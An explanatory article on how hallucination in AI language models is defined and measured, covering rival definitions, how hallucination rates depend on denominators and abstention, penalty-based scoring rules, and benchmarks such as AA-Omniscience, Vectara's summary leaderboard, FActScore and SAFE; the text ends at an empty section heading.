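# Standardised tests of whether AI systems hallucinate under different operating conditions

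## What counts as a hallucination and what a test of it consists of

A hallucination is a statement that an AI system presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the evidence it should rest on. The term is mostly used for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write by predicting one short piece of text at a time, and they can describe an invented court case as fluently as a real one. Researchers have built many tests of how often models hallucinate, but the results are hard to compare because the tests run under different conditions and their designers disagree about what counts as a hallucination.

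*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the disagreement with an example. A user gives a model a short document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, then asks where, according to the document, the Games took place. The answer "Mars" would match the document but be false about the world. *HalluLens* classes the true answer, "Paris", as the hallucination, because the user asked about the document and "Paris" contradicts it.

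*Factuality* is a statement's agreement with the facts, and *faithfulness* is its agreement with a source the system received, whether or not that source is right. A chatbot that quotes an outdated travel allowance from last year's staff handbook is faithful to the handbook but not factual. If it gave the current allowance instead, its answer would be factual but not faithful.

True statements that the source does not contain are common too. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence machine summaries of BBC articles. One article covered the race for London mayor without giving the year of the election. A model's summary supplied "2016", which was correct, and so did the journalist who wrote the BBC's own summary. Maynez and colleagues thought such additions acceptable when they are true, and noted that the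 field had no consensus on the point. Their own count gives a reason for caution, though: over 90% of the hallucinations that brought in material from outside the article were wrong. (Those were the systems of 2020, far weaker than today's.)

The same gap appears in Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search results. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the start-up Oumi analysed 4,326 searches and found 85% of answers correct with the Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3. Yet the share of correct answers that a reader could not verify from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that answers both correct and verifiable fell from about 54% of the total to about 40%. Oumi used one AI model to grade correctness and another to check whether the sources supported the answers. Google says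 the study has "serious holes".

### Rival definitions

*Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) defines a hallucination as any statement, made without qualifying language, that a competent expert judges to be incoherent, incorrect or unverified. Unverified claims include those with no source and those whose source does not settle the matter, so a true statement can count as a hallucination if it lacks a citation. A wrong guess does not count if it comes with a proper warning.

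*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a hallucination as an output supported by neither the documents given to the model nor the knowledge stored in its parameters (the numbers set during training, loosely its memory).

Another of Bang and colleagues' Olympic examples counts as a hallucination under one of these definitions but not the other. A model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in December 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers that they were in Tokyo in 2021. Norman and colleagues' expert would have to call this a hallucination, because the answer is wrong and unqualified. Fan and colleagues would not, and neither would Bang and colleagues, whose definition is similar, because the model accurately reproduced training data that had become outdated.

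The narrower definition helps anyone trying to repair a model. Training the model to decline when unsure removes inventions, but it would still need new information, such as an up-to-date document, to learn about Paris. The distinction matters little to the person who asked, because either way they were given a wrong answer as fact. It is also hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely inspect training data. Bang and colleagues draw questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models trained on it. Fan and colleagues object that a model may have picked up a claim elsewhere, so a clash with Wikipedia does not prove a clash with the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) raises a related doubt about older question sets, because researchers have generally not established that training data contain the answers to all their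 questions.

Fan and colleagues' solution is to require a citation for each factual claim, then check that the source exists and supports the claim. This is workable, but it doesn't quite measure hallucination as they defined it, because a model that recalls a fact correctly but cites the wrong paper fails.

They also exclude three sorts of error: retrieval errors, where a search step fetches irrelevant documents; errors from stale or skewed training data; and faulty reasoning, such as 1 + 1 = 3. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) makes different exclusions: planning errors, where a system assesses the situation correctly but chooses a bad action, and incentive errors, where training has pushed a model to sound confident although it may be uncertain. Excluding incentive errors is difficult in practice because a tester sees only the text, and a false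 sentence looks the same whatever caused it.

Liu and colleagues propose that every test should state three things that most leave implicit. The *reference world* determines what counts as true, the *view* is the part of that world the model can see, and the *conflict policy* determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. With these fixed, each claim *c* in the answer to an input *x* receives a value *T(x, c)* of true, false or unknown, and the answer hallucinates if *T(x, c)* = false for at least one claim. In the Mars example, "Paris" is false if the document takes precedence, and "Mars" is false if the world does. Testers can still disagree about which should take precedence, but the definition requires them to state their choice. It also changes some verdicts. A detail that the source neither supports nor rules out would be unknown, whereas Maynez and colleagues counted every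 unsupported phrase as a hallucination.

### The model and the system around it

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) defines an AI model as a "model used in an AI system" in a draft amendment to its AI vocabulary. The model is the trained network, and the system is that network plus the operator's standing instructions, any documents or search tools it can access, and the user interface.

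Hallucination rates are often reported with only the model's name, without the conditions it ran under. In Fan and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. If the search tool fetches the wrong page and the model reports that page accurately, the user still reads something false, even though the model was faithful to its source. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, therefore treat hallucination as a property of a whole configuration (the input, the output, the available evidence and the unit of evaluation) rather than an intrinsic property of a model.

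### The parts of a test

Fan and colleagues' benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, has the six parts that any test of hallucination needs.

| Part | What it is | In Fan and colleagues' benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | The input that calls for a factual answer | 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming |
| Operating condition | Anything about the system or its use that a tester can hold fixed or vary | Web search on or off, reasoning effort, position in the conversation |
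| Response | What the system produces, which may be an *abstention* (declining to answer, or saying that the answer is not known) | Three answers per conversation, with instructions to cite sources; a second model writes the follow-up questions |
| Evidence | What the tester compares the response with | Cited sources, in full text where needed, and other web pages |
| Grader | The person, program or model that decides whether the response hallucinates | A language model, GPT-5-mini |
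| Metric | The formula that turns verdicts into a score | Hallucinated claims divided by claims checked; for programming, responses with a hallucination divided by all responses |

The question and the evidence largely determine the kind of test. In a *closed-book test*, the model answers from memory, without documents or search. In a *document-based test*, it must answer from supplied text. A *fabrication probe* concerns something that does not exist or that the source does not contain, so any specific answer is an invention. Bang and colleagues' example is a request to describe Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore they made up.

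Graders also make mistakes. On a sample of ten responses, Fan and colleagues' grader agreed with the consensus of two human annotators on 87.9% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim. The two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%.

A *hallucination rate* is the number of hallucinated units divided by a stated total, and it means little unless both the unit and the total are known. The unit may be a whole response or an *atomic claim*, which is one separately checkable statement from a longer answer. If a system gives 100 answers of five claims each, and 20 of the 500 claims are hallucinations, the rate per claim is 4%. The rate per response could be anywhere from 4%, if the 20 claims are all in four answers, to 20%, if each is in a different answer. Fan and colleagues count claims in three subject areas and responses in programming, then average the four rates. Their rates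 of 60.0% and 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore mix two units. These figures can be used to compare configurations within that benchmark, but neither is the probability that a given sentence is wrong.

### One rate for each condition

*Susceptibility* is how much one system's hallucination rate varies with the conditions. To measure it, a tester keeps the questions and the grader fixed, changes one condition, and reports the rate for each setting.

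*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a software agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, looking for a configuration file. The agent may give the right location when it sees the full directory listing, invent one when it sees only part of the listing, and invent a different one when an old log contradicts what is now on the screen. The benchmark includes small simulated worlds of rooms, doors and objects, where a program has access to the true state and can label every answer.

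One of their comparisons changes only how the model receives the scene. GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 1.1% with a structured list of objects and 3.1% with a map drawn in text characters. Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose from 3.8% to 5.1%. GPT-5.5 had the lower rate in both formats but was more susceptible to the change, since its rate rose more in both absolute and relative terms.

An overall rate also depends on how many questions of each sort the test contains. GPT-5.5's rate across these worlds was 5.0% overall, 0.4% on questions about what was directly visible and 25.3% on questions about the consequences of actions. A test with nine visible-scene questions for every consequence question would give it about 3%, and an even split would give it about 13%. The mix can also change how models rank. Kimi K2.6 had a lower overall rate than GPT-4o (9.3% against 12.6%) but a much higher one on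 consequence questions (47.4% against 29.0%). The mix that matters to a buyer is the *use profile*, the share of real use that falls under each operating condition. A benchmark's designers have no particular reason to match it.

Predicting what happens after an action is a reasoning task, so many of the errors behind that 25.3% would probably not count as hallucinations under Fan and colleagues' definition.

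### Conditions and validity

Four operating conditions need explaining. *Context length* is the amount of text available to the model when it answers, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Developers count it in tokens, the word pieces that models process. *Temperature* controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely one. Higher settings give more varied answers, so testers may need to run each question several times. *Retrieval* means fetching documents, from the web or a private collection, and placing them in the context before the model answers. *Reasoning effort* controls how much intermediate working the model produces before its final answer.

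*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. Fan and colleagues doubt that document-based tests have it, because success depends partly on whether a model obeys the instruction to use only the supplied text. A model that answers "Paris" to the Mars question could have misread the document, or it could have read the document and corrected it. *External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. Liu and colleagues' simulated rooms give them exact labels but are less realistic, which is partly why they add tasks built from records of an agent's work on a Linux computer.

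No single test of hallucination has become the accepted standard, although many benchmarks and several guides exist. Norman and colleagues observe that the field has not settled on one operational definition. The nearest candidate for a shared method is ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed standard for assessing text systems that use generative AI. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reported in April that the proposal aims to make results reproducible and comparable, and that it builds on Singapore's starter kit for testing applications. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as a work item, with a draft from a working group. ISO's specification on testing AI systems (2025) and a framework for evaluating large models from the engineering association IEEE (2025) are finished, but both are general in scope and neither is a dedicated hallucination test.

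## Theory: how the scoring rule decides what a hallucination rate means

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or abstain, and a test's scoring rule determines which scores higher. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) builds the best-known account of hallucination around this point. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. Half of the argument is a theorem about *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The other half covers the later stage, when developers adjust the model and compare versions by their benchmark scores. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* with experiments on four leading models.

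### Why pretraining leaves errors on rare facts

The theorem ties writing valid text to a simpler job, recognising it. Divide all plausible texts into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*, and assume that the training text contains no errors. Now make a pile of texts, half of them drawn from the training distribution and half picked at random from the errors, and sort it into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting: call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

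err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_sort is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly. The term *δ* measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cut-off and their true total probability.

The model can sort texts wrongly in two ways, and each implies that it will also make errors when it writes. If it accepts a false text, it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*| and will sometimes write it. If it rejects many valid texts, then much of the true distribution lies below the cut-off, and a calibrated model must place about the same total probability there. Valid texts below the cut-off can account for only a small part of that probability, at most |*V*|/|*E*|, so the rest must be on errors.

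A model can tell correct spelling from mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary, and each has 364 wrong dates for one right date. For arbitrary facts like these, the lower limit on the error rate is roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. Statisticians have long used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full formula subtracts corrections that, with 100 million training examples, lower this limit to about 18%, before any allowance for miscalibration.

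This result makes the strong assumption that each question has one right answer, which can be written in only one way and is unrelated to the answers to other questions. It also assumes that the training data contain questions from the same distribution as those the model later faces. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic, but they expect more errors when it doesn't hold. Most importantly, the result assumes that the model is calibrated. A database that answers the questions it contains and says "I don't know" to all others makes no errors, and the theorem implies only that it is badly calibrated. So the limit applies to pretrained models, and later training can bring a chatbot's error rate below it.

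The theorem extends one in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that did not include prompts or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework defines a fact as whatever the source distribution contains. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated a truth that Wikipedia lacks.

Rare facts don't explain all hallucinations either. Books and articles tend to appear many times in training data, on publishers' pages, CVs and reference lists, yet invented references are a notorious kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than a database would. Extra errors don't refute a lower limit, but testers can't use the limit to predict where errors will be worst.

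### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain on birthdays it doesn't know, but most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average. This is better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero, even at 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale may score an abstention lower than an answer with factual errors.

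The arithmetic is correct. Whether these benchmarks also keep models hallucinating depends on how much developers let the scores guide them, and Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which a change in scoring changed how a developer trained a model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, states that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations". It also gives an example of a developer resisting the incentive.

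### One set of results, three hallucination rates

That example uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The older model's accuracy is two points higher. Its hallucination rate is also higher, but how much higher depends on the denominator used.

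| Wrong answers divided by | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 26/100 = 26.0% | 75/100 = 75.0% | 49.0 |
| Questions attempted | 26/48 = 54.2% | 75/99 = 75.8% | 21.6 |
| Questions not answered correctly | 26/78 = 33.3% | 75/76 = 98.7% | 65.4 |

All of these are legitimate hallucination rates. Dividing wrong answers by all questions gives the chance that someone who asks such a question receives a wrong answer. Dividing by attempts gives the chance that an answer is wrong, which matters to a reader who already has one. Dividing by the questions the model did not answer correctly, as the AA-Omniscience benchmark does, gives the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer when it could have abstained.

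GPT-5-thinking-mini does better on all three rates, but a model can do better on some and worse on others. Imagine a model that gets 80% right and 15% wrong and abstains on 5%. Its hallucination rate is 15% over all questions and 16% over attempts, both far lower than GPT-5-thinking-mini's. Over questions not answered correctly, its rate is 75%, more than twice as high as GPT-5-thinking-mini's. The imaginary model knows much more, but it more often answers anyway when it doesn't know, so it could rank above or below GPT-5-thinking-mini depending on which rate is reported as the "hallucination rate".

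Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison for the *Nature* version, calling the newer model GPT-5-mini, and then added an instruction that stated the scoring rule and told the models never to abstain. GPT-5-mini's wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7% of all questions, and its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, which put it ahead of o4-mini at 20.2%. The model's knowledge was the same throughout, so a tester who reports its error rate without the instruction omits the largest influence on that rate.

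The rerun also suggests that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. The instruction raised the share of questions it answered by about 62 percentage points, but the share it answered correctly by only about 6 points. If its original answers didn't change, about 10% of the new guesses were right, compared with 43% of the original answers.

### What refusal does to the rate

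A model that refuses every question gives no wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is zero over all questions and zero over questions not answered correctly. Its rate over attempts is zero divided by zero, which *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) treats as undefined. A model can still get a rate of zero over attempts by answering one question correctly and refusing the rest. A report of any of the three rates should therefore also give the abstention rate or its complement, *coverage*, the share of questions answered.

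Reporting coverage (the share of questions answered) alongside the error rate among released answers shows whether a system is better at judging its answers or just refuses more often. Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release. On the question set TriviaQA, the selector had 30.9% coverage and a 14.5% error rate among released answers, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a simpler confidence filter. The selector refused less often than the filter, so more refusals can't explain its lower error rate.

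### A penalty that sets a threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose to combine the two numbers in one score and to tell the model how it works. The tester picks a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

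The denominator is positive, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, while the *Nature* version gives it as 3. If a model is 80% sure, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

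Applied to OpenAI's published figures, the rule gives these scores per 100 questions:

| *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Refusing everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −212 | −651 | 0 |

The ranking reverses once *t* passes about 0.04, so the newer model scores higher under almost any penalty. But from *t* = 0.5 upwards, both models score below the zero they would get by answering no questions. A model's score is positive only if the share of its attempted answers that are correct exceeds *t*, and for GPT-5-thinking-mini that share is 22/48, or 46%.

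However, neither model was told of any penalty before it answered, and each might have abstained more if it had been. This is why the proposal states the scoring rule in the prompt, which Kalai and colleagues call an *open rubric*. School examinations and machine learning have long used penalties for wrong answers. The newer parts of the proposal are telling the model the penalty and adding it to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, instead of creating another hallucination test.

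Kalai and colleagues tested the incentive on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it finds that its answers disagree. Ordinary accuracy scoring made the safeguard look harmful for every model. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, although its wrong answers also fell, from about 28% to 9%. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. At zero penalty, though, the safeguard worked differently, because the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

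### Who chooses the threshold, and what it costs

No value of *t* suits every question, because a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry. Kalai and colleagues accept this but argue that a stated threshold is fair even if it is arbitrary or random, because every model faces the same known rule and one good model can do well at all thresholds. If the penalty were hidden, developers would have to guess how cautious the tester wanted their models to be.

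Stating the scoring rule in the prompt does more to make the test fair than to make it relevant to real use. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be, and the *Nature* version acknowledges that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. A model that abstains correctly when told that a wrong answer loses 3 points may still guess when unsure if it is given no rule, so a buyer also needs the hallucination rate measured without one.

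A strict threshold can also make a model less useful. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, estimated the probability that each answer from 12 small open models was right and released only those above the threshold. The models then answered 46% of questions at *t* = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The scoring rule does discourage needless refusals: at *t* = 0.75, declining a question with an 80% chance of success forfeits 0.2 expected points. But when a model knows little, few of its answers clear a strict threshold, so it has few chances to earn points. The rule also has no category for an answer such as "probably 1987, but check", which Norman and colleagues' definition would accept as a properly qualified guess. Kalai and colleagues admit that right, wrong and abstain are crude categories.

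### Do models follow a stated threshold?

The proposal works as intended only if models adjust to the number in the prompt. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) reported that several leading models almost never abstained, even when penalties were so extreme that abstaining often was the best strategy. The four models in the *Nature* test did abstain more as *t* rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points.

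Moon's experiment, from November 2026, shows that a tester could easily mistake a model's reaction to the prompt's wording for compliance with the rule. Moon tested 12 models, which were training stages of four families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At *t* = 0.75 they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention started at 93%, so it had little room to rise, but without the line it had plenty of room and still fell by 5.5 points. Even when Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, the threshold had little effect on whether they abstained.

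Moon recommends that testers report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it answers. The models tested were small, so the result may not carry over to the largest ones.

Models don't seem to lack a sense of confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's internal confidence predicted its abstentions about ten times as strongly as other factors, such as the difficulty of the question. One option is therefore to apply the threshold outside the model, as Moon did and as Terven and colleagues did. This requires labelled examples that resemble the questions in use. When Moon's version was calibrated on TriviaQA and moved to another question set, it did worse at *t* = 0.75 than refusing every question. Terven and colleagues' selector also did worse than refusing everything when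 they moved it from TriviaQA to NQ-Open.

The other option is training. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put Kalai and colleagues' wording in the prompt, varied *t* at random and rewarded the model accordingly. The model's refusals and errors hardly changed with *t*. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced this failure to how the training method scales rewards. It compares several responses to the same question and divides their rewards by the spread within the group. If the group contains only two outcomes, such as wrong answers and abstentions, the training signal is the same whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 9.

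He and colleagues removed that division and scaled down the largest penalties. As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on attempted questions rose from about 68% to 81%. A single model can thus learn to respond to the threshold, though 81% is short of the 90% target.

The gain was much smaller on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. The model's accuracy on attempted questions fell short of the target by an average of 38.1 percentage points, against 38.9 for a model trained on plain right-or-wrong rewards. Its average score across the thresholds improved from −0.213 to −0.107, but refusing every question would have scored zero. He and colleagues note that errors on such questions mostly reflect missing knowledge, which leaves few correct answers for a threshold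 to separate from wrong ones. But a model that knows about 5% of the answers could have met a high target by abstaining on nearly all the rest, and this model kept guessing.

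## Fixed question sets: what they ask and what they show

Most published hallucination rates come from fixed question sets. A tester gives every model the same questions under the same settings, grades the answers and ranks the models. Some sets require short answers from memory, some require summaries of a supplied text, and some require long answers with dozens of facts.

### Short answers from memory

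AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A software agent wrote the original 6,000 questions, using facts from authoritative publications on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). It then rewrote or dropped questions that were ambiguous or that depended on one source. For example, it narrowed a question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law to a Privy Council case decided in 2020, because the original question had too many possible answers. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed.

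Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough. The error rates therefore apply to specialist questions that tend to be hard for models and are not typical of what people ask a chatbot.

The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Kalai and colleagues found that such instructions can change error rates greatly, so this one is an important part of the test's conditions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original version, then sorts the answers into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). If the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Two of the published scores are

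net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score uses Kalai and colleagues' rule with a penalty of one point for each wrong answer. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

Scores have risen a great deal since. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (released in October 2026), with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers, so Fable gets about 12 questions in 100 wrong. It abstains or is partially correct on the remaining 9. Its hallucination rate is 12/(12 + 9), or about 57%. (Both published scores are rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.) This rate excludes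 the questions Fable answered correctly, so it does not mean that more than half of its answers are false.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4% at medium reasoning effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) puts its accuracy at 45% or more. Its accuracy can't be much above 66%, because Carbon would then have one of the three highest net scores, and Fable 5.2 holds all three at different effort settings. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, though Voss presents the 4.2% as how often the model hallucinates on factual questions. Carbon's wrong answers make up at most 2.3% of all questions.

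| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 79 | 45 to 66 |
| Wrong | about 12 | 1.4 to 2.3 |
| Hallucination rate as defined by the test | about 57% | about 4% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 67 | 43 to 64 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 9 points | about −29 | 24 to 53 |

Fable is the better choice for someone who wants as many answers as possible and can check them. Carbon is better where a wrong answer does serious harm. It scores higher than Fable at any penalty above about 3.5 points, even if its accuracy is only 45%. This assumes neither model would change its behaviour if a tester announced the higher penalty.

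A low rate on this measure doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, and its name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters. A model that small can't store many specialist facts, but it can learn to answer "I don't know" when asked about them.

The overall ranking also doesn't show differences between subjects, so the top model may not be the best choice for a particular field. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that, at the launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

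### Summaries of a supplied text

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, has run a well-known document-based leaderboard since 2023. Each model receives an article and must summarise it without inferring anything or drawing on its own knowledge. The summary may be at most a fifth as long as the article. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail. It excludes articles that a model declined to summarise, so Vectara also publishes an answer rate.

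This test measures faithfulness, because even a true addition would break the rules of the prompt. However, Vectara also calls it a measure of factuality in its announcement.

Each summary is scored as a whole, so models that write longer summaries are more likely to fail. Suppose each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported. A summary with five claims then fails 4.9% of the time, and one with 20 claims fails 18.2% of the time, even though the error rate per claim is the same. Vectara reports average summary length, which helps readers spot this effect, but it doesn't adjust the rate for length.

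In late 2025 Vectara replaced its test set. The original had 1,000 articles, and the leading models' scores on it had become too close to tell the models apart. The new set has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are complex texts, such as a reference manual's explanation of how a chip decides what to load when it starts up.

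Hallucination rates rose sharply on the new set, although the models had not changed. The small, cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Google's newly released and far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Larger models were still above 10% in May 2026. The software vendor CodingFleet's copy of the leaderboard lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 10.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0%. All three have since been succeeded by newer models.

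It is odd that stronger models are worse at sticking to a text in front of them. They may write longer summaries, or draw sensible inferences that the prompt forbids but many readers would welcome. They may also misread more, though that seems unlikely. The leaderboard's single number doesn't show which explanation is right. Outsiders can't easily check either, because the articles are private and the grader belongs to the company that publishes the ranking and sells a tool for correcting hallucinations.

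Vectara also sorted the articles into ten groups by length and found that longer articles generally had higher hallucination rates. This doesn't isolate the effect of input length, because each group contained different articles. The longer ones may have been more technical, and they allowed longer summaries.

### Long answers, one claim at a time

A page-long biography can contain 40 facts, most of them right. A single true-or-false grade for the whole text loses nearly all the information, so researchers grade each atomic claim separately. Two methods from 2023 and 2024 established this approach, and later tests have modified both.

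In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked models for biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages. An invented sentence will illustrate the automatic version of their method: "Ada Brown, a chemist, was born in Leeds in 1950."

1. A language model splits the sentence into atomic claims: Brown was a chemist, she was born in Leeds, she was born in 1950.
2. A search program fetches Wikipedia passages relevant to each claim.
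3. A language model reads the passages and judges whether they support the claim.
4. The score for the biography is the share of its claims that have support. The model's score is the average over all the biographies it agreed to write.

Human annotators doing the same job by hand gave the ChatGPT of that time 58%. The automatic score came within about two percentage points of theirs. However, a grader can match the average while misjudging many individual claims, if it accepts about as many false claims as it rejects true ones.

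FActScore measures only precision, so a model can do well by writing one safe sentence. It also checks claims against Wikipedia, so a true claim fails if Wikipedia doesn't mention it.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to fix both problems in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Their question set, LongFact, has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, all written by GPT-4. Their grader, SAFE, also begins by splitting the answer into claims. It then rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, so "she won it in 1987" would name the person and the prize, and discards claims irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it runs several Google searches, one after another, and labels the claim according to whether the results support it. On about 16,000 claims, SAFE's labels matched those of paid human annotators 72% of the time.

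To stop short answers from winning automatically, Wei and colleagues combined precision with a kind of recall. If an answer has *S* supported claims and *N* unsupported ones, and the tester decides that a full answer needs *K* supported claims, then

precision *P* = *S*/(*S* + *N*), recall *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1), score = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

When *K* is 64, one of the values used in the paper, an answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.625 (40/64), so it scores 0.70. An answer with 10 supported claims and no unsupported ones has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.16, so it scores 0.27. Favouring the longer answer may suit someone who wants a thorough briefing, but the score is not a hallucination rate, and a reader worried about false statements needs to see precision separately.

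FActScore and SAFE treat everything in an answer as checkable, but long answers also contain advice, opinions and hypothetical examples. Song, Kim and Iyyer's *VeriScore* (2024) addresses this weakness by extracting only the claims that can be checked against evidence. Fan and colleagues' benchmark, described earlier, goes further by requiring the model to cite a source for each claim. The older question sets are still in use. OpenAI, for example, reported results on LongFact when it launched GPT-5.

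Some newer tests check claims as part of grading real work. In the version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, AI agents carry out 120 private legal tasks, and graders check each document the agents produce against the source files. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is much harsher than averaging over claims, but probably closer to how a law firm would judge a brief with one invented precedent.

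### Easy questions, asked again and again

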